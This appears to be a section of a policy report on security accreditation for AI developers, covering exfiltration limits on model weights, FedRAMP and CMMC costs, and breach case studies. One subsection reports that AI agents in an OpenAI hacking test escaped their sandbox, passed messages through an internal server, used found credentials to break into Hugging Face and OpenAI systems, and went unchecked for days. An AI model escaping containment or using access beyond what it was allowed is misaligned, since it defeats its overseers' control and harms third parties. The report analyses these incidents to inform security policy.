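Other guides connect AI risks to existing controls. MITRE's SAFE-AI framework, published in 2025, matches threats to AI systems with controls in SP 800-53. A Department of Defense guide has tables of security priorities for an AI system's infrastructure and model. Both can help an official choose controls from a long catalog, but a list of relevant controls doesn't establish how strong each one must be to stop a particular attacker.

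### Working one control: a limit on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data shows how much depends on the details. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Its weights fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the connection out of the building can carry only 10 megabits per second, copying the weights takes:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days

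A good security team could notice a nine-day transfer at full speed, but a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work well with each weight cut to half a byte, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a thief needs to transfer at most a tenth of the model's actual size.

RAND's SL4 benchmark is far stricter than a limit of 10 megabits per second. RAND suggests limiting the data that can leave in a year to about 5% of the weights' size, which is 50 gigabytes for this model.

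| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| Weights cut to half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 10 years |
| A tenth of the full size | 0.1 terabytes | 22 hours | 2 years |

Spread evenly over a year, 50 gigabytes is about 12,700 bits per second, so the 10-megabit connection is nearly 800 times too fast. At about four bytes per token, the slower rate would allow roughly 400 tokens of text a second, enough for only a handful of busy users. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some called it extremely useful, while others said it wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

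The limit suits a research cluster better, because researchers often need only short results from a very large model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send out less, for example by removing a model's written reasoning and keeping only its final answer. Their approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they haven't yet set a number for the limit.

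No federal baseline discussed here appears to require a limit tied to the size of a file. The closest control in NIST's catalog is SC-7(10), which requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test its defenses as often as it chooses. NIST suggests measures such as watching for unusual traffic and disconnecting unneeded network links. A vendor could meet the control by running monitoring software on a connection fast enough to send out the whole model in an afternoon. The SL5 draft keeps NIST's sentence and adds a hardware limit, which works even if nobody notices the theft.

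An agency could ask for this without a new control catalog. It could keep SC-7(10) and, for every system that holds the weights, limit the amount of data leaving each year to a set percentage of the weights' size.

### What a data limit can't protect

Developers also have algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train. These insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study, are small enough to pass through any of these limits. Such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

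A useful insight might fit on two pages. A 5-kilobyte description would take about three seconds to send at 12,700 bits per second, and an employee could also explain it aloud. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights, including six that the earlier weights study didn't list, such as drawing information out of someone in conversation or reading a screen over their shoulder.

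The main defense is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the lower levels, this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, and the company might need to restrict travel and provide housing on site. These rules would interfere with research far more than securing a file does.

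Stolen insights are less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model. But a rival state may have all of these, and could use the same insight in every model it trained afterward. If a government's contract covered only weights, the developer would decide how well to protect the insights.

### Which levels developers have reached

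No developer is likely to have reached SL5. RAND called it impossible in 2024, and the SL5 Task Force still treated it as a goal for 2028 or 2029 in March 2026. The task force's acknowledged contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow the practices in the lower security levels for protecting insights. Those levels include the matching measures for weights, so if this is right, many developers would be at about SL2.

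Developers' own statements are harder to place on the SL scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without a state's resources. It did not cover state operations aimed specifically at the company, or some insiders with access to systems that handle the weights. That target is close to SL3 but weaker on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly and recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. These recommendations don't show what level Google had achieved.

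RAND didn't set up a certification scheme, so a developer that names a level is giving its own assessment.

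## Budgeting the cost and time of authorization

A frontier developer can afford any of the accreditations described so far, but the cost can keep a company with 40 employees from selling to the government at all. Official figures are scarce, and many of the available numbers come from firms that sell compliance services.

### What FedRAMP costs

The best public figures come from *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, and cover only 2020 to 2022. Eight cloud vendors estimated that they had each spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million to get authorized, with an average of $1.55 million and a total of about $12.4 million.

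Much of this spread comes from differences in what each vendor counted. One vendor's $367,000 covered only its independent assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Four of the eight vendors left out labor and contractors, so the average is probably too low. The vendors hadn't fully tracked their spending, and GAO did not audit it.

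Most agencies that sponsored a vendor estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000 per service. Vendors in 20x need no sponsor, so agencies largely avoid this cost.

Other figures for the older route are similar but rest on weaker evidence. In the program's early years, FedRAMP's Matt Goodrich interviewed four vendors and found a median of $2.25 million, according to FedScoop's *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized*. *FedRAMP opens the door to charging CSPs*, by the assessment firm Coalfire, cites an average of $2 million from a study it calls independent.

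The website SOC2Auditors puts the cost of authorization at $250,000 to $500,000 for the Low security level, $1 million to $2 million or more for Moderate, and $2 million to $3 million or more for High. It credits these ranges to GAO's report, but the report doesn't break costs down by level. A company could use the ranges as a rough guess, but it would be inaccurate to present them to investors as government data.

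Better cost figures may not be available soon. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making vendors and assessors report what assessments cost, because it had "no insight into these costs" (FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*). A month later it dropped the plan and decided not to collect or publish the prices that vendors, assessors and advisers charge (FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, 2026), so there is no official figure for how much 20x saves. FedRAMP describes the lower classes as cheaper in its guidance but gives no dollar amount (Carbone, *FedRAMP Certification Cost in 2026*).

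The effort also varies within a class. Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) argues that vendors differ mainly in how much of their security they have already automated. A young company that built its product on a modern cloud may have an advantage here over an older, larger one.

Certification also has yearly costs. For the older route, Vanta's *FedRAMP requirements* lists monthly scans and reports, an annual outside assessment, and any extra testing an agency asks for. SOC2Auditors puts the total at $50,000 to more than $400,000 a year, but again doesn't support its figures well.

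### How long it takes

GSA (2025) announced that authorization times had fallen from over a year on average to about five weeks, and credited 20x. A founder could easily misread this as the total time under 20x, but in a July 2025 post, FedRAMP (2025) gave five weeks as the typical review time for agency authorizations, which use the older route. That figure excludes the months a vendor spends preparing.

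| Period measured | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Older route, whole process at a large company | 12 to 18 months or more | Vendor's estimate |
| Older route, FedRAMP's final review by September 2025 | Under 30 days | Official |
| 20x Low pilot, from opening to first approvals | About two months | Official dates |
| 20x Moderate pilot, from opening to first approvals | 108 days | Official dates |
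| 20x Class C, from opening to first full certification | About two months | Official dates |
| FedRAMP's review under the 2026 rules | 30 days | Official goal |

The estimate for the whole older process comes from *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026), written for the compliance company Secureframe. The 20x dates are for the fastest applicants, and the company that earned the first full Class C certificate already held a lower one. In the Moderate pilot, FedRAMP limited the first group to three vendors and had approved nine of the 14 submissions by late April 2026.

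The 30-day goal isn't a guarantee. According to FedRAMP's *Getting Certified*, the clock stops while reviewers wait for the vendor, so a slow reply can add weeks that FedRAMP's average doesn't include.

### What defense work adds

Reliable averages for IL4 to IL6 are hard to find, so the times below are planning assumptions based on what each level requires.

| Level | Assumed time after FedRAMP | Main reasons |
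|---|---|---|
| IL4 | 3 to 6 months | Defense sponsor, extra controls and DISA's review |
| IL5 | 6 to 12 months | Physical separation and deeper staff vetting |
| IL6 | 12 to 24 months | Closed network, cleared staff and a cleared facility |

Because 20x has no regular Class D route yet, a company that needs IL5 soon would probably have to find a federal sponsor and apply through the older route before it closes in June 2027.

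The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the military buy commercial technology, is trying to shorten the wait for facility clearances, which startups normally can't get without a classified contract. Under DIU's Bridge Program, launched in August 2026, a company with relevant technology would apply for a low-cost prototype contract. If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency found that the company qualified, DIU would hold the clearance for it, probably for more than a year (Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model*).

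The agency's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said that a faster process for startups had cut clearance times by a factor of five to six. Staff now check a company's people, buildings and equipment at the same time instead of one after another. At that rate, a clearance that would have taken a year would take about nine or ten weeks. The clearance would mainly let the startup join classified discussions, and its product would still need separate approval to run on a classified network.

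CMMC adds another cost if the company handles CUI on its own computers. According to CSIS, the Defense Department estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor, assuming the company already meets the security requirements. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) put the total cost at $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, but did not explain how it got these figures or separate one-time from yearly costs. Self-assessment is the usual requirement while Phase 2 is suspended, but it would still leave a company with about two-thirds of the larger figure.

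The estimate of more than $7 billion a year, cited when the department suspended Phase 2, also came from SBA data. DefenseScoop reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave it as the possible cost of the later phases to small and midsized businesses. Divided among the 120,000 small firms that SBA expected Phase 2 to affect, $7 billion a year is about $58,000 per firm. But SBA's estimate of $593,800, spread over the three years a certificate lasts, is about $198,000 a year. Both estimates can be right only if most of those firms would pay much less than $593,800.

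In its March 2025 deregulatory agenda, the White House had put the CMMC rule's impact even higher, at $42.26 billion, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*. Officials cited both totals while arguing for lighter rules, so a company planning its budget should start with the per-firm figures.

### Using another company's certified platform

A startup can avoid much of the work by installing its product on a platform that another company has already gotten accredited. The startup inherits the platform's controls, then adapts its software to the platform and documents the controls it is still responsible for.

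Vannevar, which makes AI software for national security agencies, announced in June 2026 that it had obtained FedRAMP High through Knox Systems, a company that hosts commercial software for government customers. Vannevar said this took "months" and let it keep its resources on product development (Edwards, 2026, *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*). Edwards doesn't report what Vannevar paid. Dropzone AI, whose software investigates security alerts, took a similar route in 2026 through another host, Second Front. More hosts are entering the market, including InfusionPoints, which has a 20x Class C certification for a platform built on AWS's government cloud.

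Knox advertises that a startup can inherit 60% to 80% of its controls. With a baseline of about 400, the startup would still be responsible for 80 to 160, including some of the hardest to check from outside. Vannevar would still have to control who can change its code, which users can see which records, and what its AI agents may do with those records. Dropzone's product reads an agency's security alerts, so an intruder who took it over could learn which attacks the agency had noticed. Dropzone would need to protect its updates and limit what the software can reach. Both companies would also have to secure their own laptops, source code and any models they train.

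A large cloud provider can offer a more complete shortcut by selling the product as part of its own certified service, as AWS does with Claude. Few providers will do this for a startup unless they expect many customers to want its product. A listing in a cloud provider's online marketplace handles only the sale, so the startup's service still needs certification if the agency's use is in scope.

### A budget for a 40-person company

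Suppose a company with 40 employees sells one AI product, which runs on a commercial cloud. It already has a SOC 2 report and wants Class C under 20x. Every amount and duration in this budget is an assumption. An engineer costs $240,000 a year including benefits, and a compliance specialist costs $200,000.

| Company's own certification | One-time | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers (three for six months, then one) | $360,000 | $240,000 |
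| Compliance specialist (nine months, then half-time) | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Outside adviser | $75,000 | None |
| Independent assessor | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Security tools and extra cloud costs | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Reserve for problems the assessor finds | $115,000 | None |
| **Total** | **$1,050,000** | **$550,000** |

The one-time total is about $500,000 below the average in GAO's survey, because this company needs no sponsor and has already automated much of its security. If it had to rebuild its infrastructure, $3 million would be a safer figure.

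For a certified platform, the assumed costs are $300,000 to adapt the product and join, and $350,000 a year for the host's fee and the company's own staff. The host also keeps 10% of government sales. For the cloud provider route, the assumed costs are $150,000 at the start and $100,000 a year, and the provider keeps 30% of sales.

Getting its own certification and making a first sale takes the company 12 months. That allows six months to build, two for the assessment, two for FedRAMP's review, and two for the first agency to authorize use and sign a contract. Selling through the hosted platform takes six months, and selling through the cloud provider takes nine, including the time to negotiate a deal.

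The last two rows of this table show what remains three years after the company starts, once it has paid these costs and the partner's share. They are based on steady sales and yearly costs from the month of the first sale, and exclude the cost of running and selling the product.

| | Own certification | Certified platform | Large cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $1,050,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
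| Yearly cost | $550,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| Months to first sale | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Share of sales given up | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Left after three years, sales of $1 million a year | −$150,000 | $1,075,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Left after three years, sales of $5 million a year | $7,850,000 | $10,075,000 | $7,500,000 |

With sales of $1 million a year, the company loses money on its own certificate. With sales of $5 million, the hosted platform is more profitable, mainly because the company starts selling six months earlier. If the hosted route also took a year, the profits from the two options would differ by no more than $150,000.

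After the first sale, a company's own certificate is the cheapest option if yearly sales exceed $2 million. A company might therefore start on a host's platform and seek its own certificate later. Before signing with the host, it should check whether it can take its documents and test results when it leaves.

For defense customers, the company would add the extra time for the impact level it needs. If its staff handled CUI, it would also budget as much as $388,600 for CMMC self-assessment, using SBA's figure. It could probably spend less by giving only a few employees access to CUI.

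### What the costs do to competition and security

The one-time cost of $1,050,000 is about 13% of a year's pay for 40 people earning an average of $200,000, and about 0.01% of OpenAI's quarterly revenue. Certification may cost a large company more, but the cost doesn't grow in proportion to revenue. MITRE (2024) warned that rising authorization costs were limiting innovation and competition. CSIS makes a similar point about CMMC, because a newcomer may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can bid, while established contractors already have them.

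Hosted platforms reduce this advantage but make agencies more dependent on a few hosts. A good host can afford round-the-clock monitoring that a 40-person company can't, so its customers may be much safer on its platform than on their own. But one stolen administrator account at the host could expose many products at once. A startup may also neglect security outside the platform, including on any research server that holds its model's weights, since neither the host nor its assessor has much reason to look there.

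It is hard to tell how much of the money improves security. In the worked budget, $475,000, or 45% of the one-time cost, goes to the assessor, adviser and compliance specialist, who mostly produce and check evidence. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, told the Defense Department that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves (Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). The complaint is plausible, though EDUCAUSE's members would benefit from less paperwork. Four vendors made a related complaint to GAO, saying they had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in separate commercial and government environments.

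Some spending on evidence also improves security, though. An automated check that finds an open storage area within an hour helps the company as much as it helps the assessor. 20x should put more of the budget into checks like this. Aprio also expects 20x to let vendors run one secure commercial cloud for all their customers instead of a separate government copy that falls behind.

Supporters of cheaper entry can also reply that a demanding check doesn't improve the security of vendors that never undergo it. In early fiscal 2023, nine agencies told OMB they were using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized. If certification is affordable, more of those services may undergo some outside examination. The early response to the new rules is encouraging. FedRAMP received nearly 30 requests for Marketplace listings in less than 30 days (FedRAMP 2026), and Fitzgerald counted 11 Class A certifications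 by November 10.

This is a good argument for an inexpensive first step, but Class A covers only seven of the 46 indicators. The benefit depends on whether vendors move up to higher classes or agencies begin to treat the lowest class as sufficient. Financial help could let more vendors enter without lowering the standard. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have programs that can help manufacturers pay for CMMC compliance, and CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans for small contractors.

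## Checking whether accredited companies are harder to breach

The cost of authorization is easier to justify if accredited companies are harder to break into. Audits give some idea of whether companies follow the security rules, but establishing whether following them keeps attackers out is much harder.

### What audits have found

The Defense Department's inspector general found violations at all ten research contractors in its 2022 review. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether a compliant contractor would have suffered fewer breaches.

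According to ProPublica, GAO found around 2020 that agencies' reviews of cloud services were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP authorized many of the services despite missing details. A former reviewer said FedRAMP then began to examine new applications more closely.

Vendors can also mislead the assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. Prosecutors allege that she hid a cloud platform's weaknesses from its assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors did not charge, says it reported the matter to the government itself. If the allegations are true, assessors can be fooled even while watching a live system, as they do for much of a FedRAMP 20x assessment.

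If some certified services never met the requirements, comparing certified services with uncertified ones measures the effect of having a certificate rather than of the security measures it requires. Those measures might prevent more breaches if every vendor carried them out.

### Why breach rates are hard to compare

Companies that seek accreditation differ from those that don't. They may have more money and security staff, and may have met most of the requirements before they applied. These differences can distort a comparison of how often the two groups are breached.

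Suppose 1,000 well-run companies each have a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, 1,000 badly run companies each have a 6% chance, and accreditation doesn't change either risk. Suppose also that 80% of the well-run companies and 20% of the badly run ones get accredited.

| | Accredited | Not accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 800 | 200 |
| Badly run companies | 200 | 800 |
| Expected breaches in a year | 28 | 52 |
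| True breach rate | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Share of breaches that companies discover | 90% | 40% |
| Breach rate that a researcher would see | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The unaccredited companies' true breach rate is almost twice that of the accredited companies, even though accreditation had no effect. But accredited companies may keep better logs and have stricter reporting duties, so they may discover breaches that other companies miss. A researcher who counted only discovered breaches would conclude that accreditation was slightly harmful. Accredited companies may also attract better attackers, because they hold government data.

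A fair study would need a lot of companies too. Suppose accreditation cut the yearly risk of a breach from 4% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need to follow about 1,100 accredited companies and as many similar unaccredited ones for a year. Private assessors had certified almost 1,100 companies at CMMC Level 2 by March 2026, so a study of defense contractors might just be possible. The suspension of CMMC's second phase could help provide a comparison group, since some companies got certified shortly before it and similar ones may have dropped their plans shortly after.

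There are far too few frontier AI developers for a study like this. Evidence about them will have to come from individual incidents and from larger groups of ordinary technology companies.

### The 2023 theft of government email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

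When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a digitally signed token, which the mail servers accept as proof of who the person is. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could make their own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have worked on organizations' accounts, but another flaw made their mail servers accept it. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. When the board published its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

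Microsoft also missed the intrusion. The State Department's security staff noticed it because they had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive license.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud companies used security controls that Microsoft lacked.

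ProPublica identified the breached service as GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized. The stolen emails were therefore inside an accredited boundary. The system that held the key was probably outside it, since Microsoft had made the key for consumers. Today's scope test still depends on the vendor's own understanding of how its systems connect, so Microsoft would have had no reason to list a consumer key that, as far as it knew, couldn't open a government mailbox.

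An AI developer could make the same mistake. An assessor might find the government copy of a model well protected and never learn that an old credential on a research machine also gives access to it.

### FedRAMP's review of GCC High

GCC High is a stricter Microsoft cloud used by the Justice Department, other agencies and many defense contractors. FedRAMP began reviewing it in April 2020, after the Justice Department had approved it. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. They told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail, but that Microsoft never did.

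Two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed, according to a former reviewer. Kratos disputes this and says it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of work. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. The new team finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services. It found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the system's overall security. FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions, largely because agencies already depended on it.

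Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it had met the conditions of the authorization. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft's public reply, company vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer added that authorizations commonly include a list of remaining problems to fix under supervision.

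ProPublica's account concerns missing evidence rather than a known breach of GCC High. But a certificate is supposed to help an agency tell a well-protected service from a poorly protected one, and the reviewers couldn't tell which kind GCC High was. FedRAMP did attach a report warning agencies about unknown risks, so agencies that read the package would have learned more than those that only checked for the certificate.

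The case is also some evidence for close inspection. One reviewer told Justice officials that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside part of the service. But FedRAMP had little power to insist on inspection once agencies were using the product.

FedRAMP may have fewer resources now. ProPublica reported that the program had about two dozen staff and a yearly budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. GSA says FedRAMP has stronger oversight than it did in 2020, and that its job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. ProPublica found that many agencies lack the staff to make that judgment.

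### Engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Defense rules bar foreign nationals from the most sensitive data, and Microsoft hadn't told the department about the arrangement. Microsoft called the work "tightly monitored" and said it had several layers of protection. After the story appeared, Microsoft announced it would stop using China-based engineers for defense work.

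Justice Department officials learned from the same reporting that Microsoft had used this arrangement in GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020.

The engineers worked on systems inside accredited boundaries, so the rules on staff applied. ProPublica didn't report that any of them stole data. But the government didn't know who was doing the work, which matters for model weights because an insider with the right access can copy them without breaking in.

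### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report describes how AI agents running on these models escaped the test environment.

The test machines were supposed to have no open route to the internet, but they could fetch software through an internal server running Artifactory. Agents used this server to leave messages for one another, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test. They used login credentials they found on the public internet and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets, and to download four private code repositories.

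The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI. They gained administrator access to some of its cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the intrusion. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about earlier agents. Staff traced the alert to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over the Artifactory server and shut it down. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and the new escape began the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

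OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents moved through a research environment separate from the production service, so the affected systems were probably outside the boundary of OpenAI's FedRAMP certification, although OpenAI's report doesn't discuss the boundary. If so, OpenAI probably had nothing to report under FedRAMP's definition of an incident. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 4 that agencies could now use GPT-5.6 models through the certified version of ChatGPT Enterprise.

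This doesn't show that the certified service was unsafe. It does show how little a certificate can reveal about the rest of a company.

FedRAMP's requirements might have helped if they had applied to the research environment. Many of the research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, the kind of practice that the 20x indicators on access and secrets discourage. OpenAI has since planned tighter network and access limits across its research systems, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. But the agents relied partly on previously unknown flaws, and an alert doesn't help much if staff decide to let the test continue.

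### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Three months later, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security startup, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral told Anthropic what it had found.

Cathedral's AI agents exploited flaws in third-party administration and sales products and reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic said the exposed information came only from its IT, sales and human resources work, and that Cathedral hadn't reached model weights, source code or users' conversations. It said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it,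 and that it blocked the agents the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

The affected systems were probably outside any accredited boundary. Sales and personnel software doesn't normally handle agency data, and Claude for Government runs in a separate environment. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance doesn't cover every business application it uses.

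Anthropic's account suggests that the barriers between its office systems and its weights held. Even so, salary records and internal messages would help a spy find employees with access to the weights, then bribe or deceive them.

| Incident | Affected system | Inside an accredited boundary? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft, 2023 | Government mailboxes | Yes | ProPublica identifies the service as FedRAMP-authorized |
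| Email theft, 2023 | System that held the signing key | Probably not | Inference: Microsoft made the key for consumer accounts |
| Engineers in China | Defense cloud and GCC High | Yes, but no reported theft | The engineers maintained government systems |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Research environment | Probably not | Inference: separate from the production service |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hugging Face's production servers | Unclear | OpenAI's report doesn't address this |
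| Anthropic, October 2026 | IT, sales and human resources systems | Probably not | Inference: such systems normally hold no agency data |

### The demand for fixes within days

FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 by arguing that companies should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies if they can't fix dangerous flaws quickly. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reported that FedRAMP expects vendors to deal with serious flaws in internet-facing systems within two to four days.

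Some companies replied that they don't have the resources, and even the largest may struggle. ProPublica reporter Dudley (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in April 2026 alone. A Microsoft manager told colleagues that the model was finding flaws faster than they could fix them.

Waterman is right about the direction. Attackers can use similar models, so a flaw left unfixed for a month is more dangerous than it was a few years ago. The rule also gives vendors a reason to automate their fixes, which would help protect model weights on any system that gets them.

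But a repair deadline starts only when the vendor learns about a flaw, so it wouldn't have stopped the agents that used an unknown flaw in Artifactory. In the 2023 email theft, replacing the 2016 key on schedule would have helped more than fixing software flaws faster. And FedRAMP's deadline applies only to the certified service, so a developer could meet it while leaving its research machines unpatched for weeks.

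### A hardened network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes what current models can do against a network that follows good security practice. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

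OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against being used for hacking, so the result doesn't show what the public could do with the version OpenAI sells.

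The lack of defenders probably matters most. An alert team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and cut off its access, as Anthropic says it did with Cathedral on the day it detected the agents. In the Hugging Face incident, which involved a working company's systems, the agents kept going for days, although Hugging Face's network may have been easier to enter than Zero Energy.

Waterman's four-day deadline is long enough for six median runs one after another. A vendor that takes the full four days may therefore be too late once a model has information about a flaw.

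The cost also weakens an assumption behind RAND's security levels. The $1,000 that RAND allowed its weakest attacker would now pay for almost six runs, at the median cost, of a model that can do original security research. A developer at SL1 or SL2 may face a much more skilled attacker than RAND assumed for those levels, if that attacker can get a similar model without its safeguards. But Zero Energy was not built to any of RAND's levels and didn't simulate a store of weights, so the test doesn't show which level would have withstood the attack.

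### How far these cases go

All the cases here became public because something went wrong. When a login check stops a thief, or an assessor has a vendor delete a forgotten account, the public usually doesn't hear about it. The cases therefore can't show how often accreditation prevents a breach, or that it never does.

A certificate doesn't guarantee security. Hackers stole email from one authorized service, and FedRAMP authorized another that its reviewers couldn't properly assess. But both examples come from one very large company with a lot of old software. A young AI developer that built its service recently might be easier to assess.

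The systems affected in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents probably never went through accreditation, so the incidents are weaker evidence about whether it works. They do more to show that attackers can cause serious trouble in the parts of a developer that accreditation doesn't cover.

The government could learn more from each incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that FedRAMP set up special reviews of authorized services after especially serious incidents. If FedRAMP published whether each affected system was inside the authorization boundary, which requirements the vendor had passed, and which safeguard failed, buyers would gradually learn which requirements improve security. Reviews of AI developers would also need to cover incidents in research systems, where model weights may be at risk even when no agency data is.

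## Selling to allied governments under their own schemes

An AI developer with US accreditation usually needs another assessment before it can sell to an allied government. The main allied schemes require many of the same safeguards as FedRAMP, so the developer can reuse much of its work. The schemes differ more on who assesses the developer, where the data must stay and whether a foreign company may run the service.

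### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who assesses | What is in scope | Ownership and location | US evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: IRAP | A government-endorsed assessor; each agency then authorizes its own use | The provider and the cloud services it puts forward | Hosts of PROTECTED data need a separate certification that covers ownership | Useful, but not accepted in place of an assessment |
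| UK: cloud security principles | Mostly the vendor, whose statements the buyer judges | The cloud service | The buyer weighs both | The buyer can take it into account |
| UK: Cyber Essentials | A licensed certification body | The whole company's IT, or a separately managed part | Neither is a bar | Buyers can accept proof of equivalent safeguards |
| Canada: assessment for Protected B | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | The cloud service | Storage in Canada is the preferred option | Useful, because the controls draw on NIST's catalog |
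| Germany: C5 | An independent auditor | The cloud service | The vendor must disclose locations and jurisdiction | The auditor can reuse overlapping tests |
| France: SecNumCloud | An approved evaluator; the national cyber agency decides | The cloud service | Both matter, and the rules are strict | Can't satisfy the ownership rules |
| Japan: ISMAP | A registered audit firm; a government body lists approved services | The cloud service | The vendor must disclose locations and foreign laws that may apply | Useful, but a separate audit is needed |

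France's rules are the hardest for an American company to meet. A SecNumCloud provider must have its headquarters in the European Union and keep customer data there. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the company, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. An American cloud company can't meet these limits, but it can license its technology to a provider that can. S3NS, which the French company Thales controls, offers Google's cloud technology this way.

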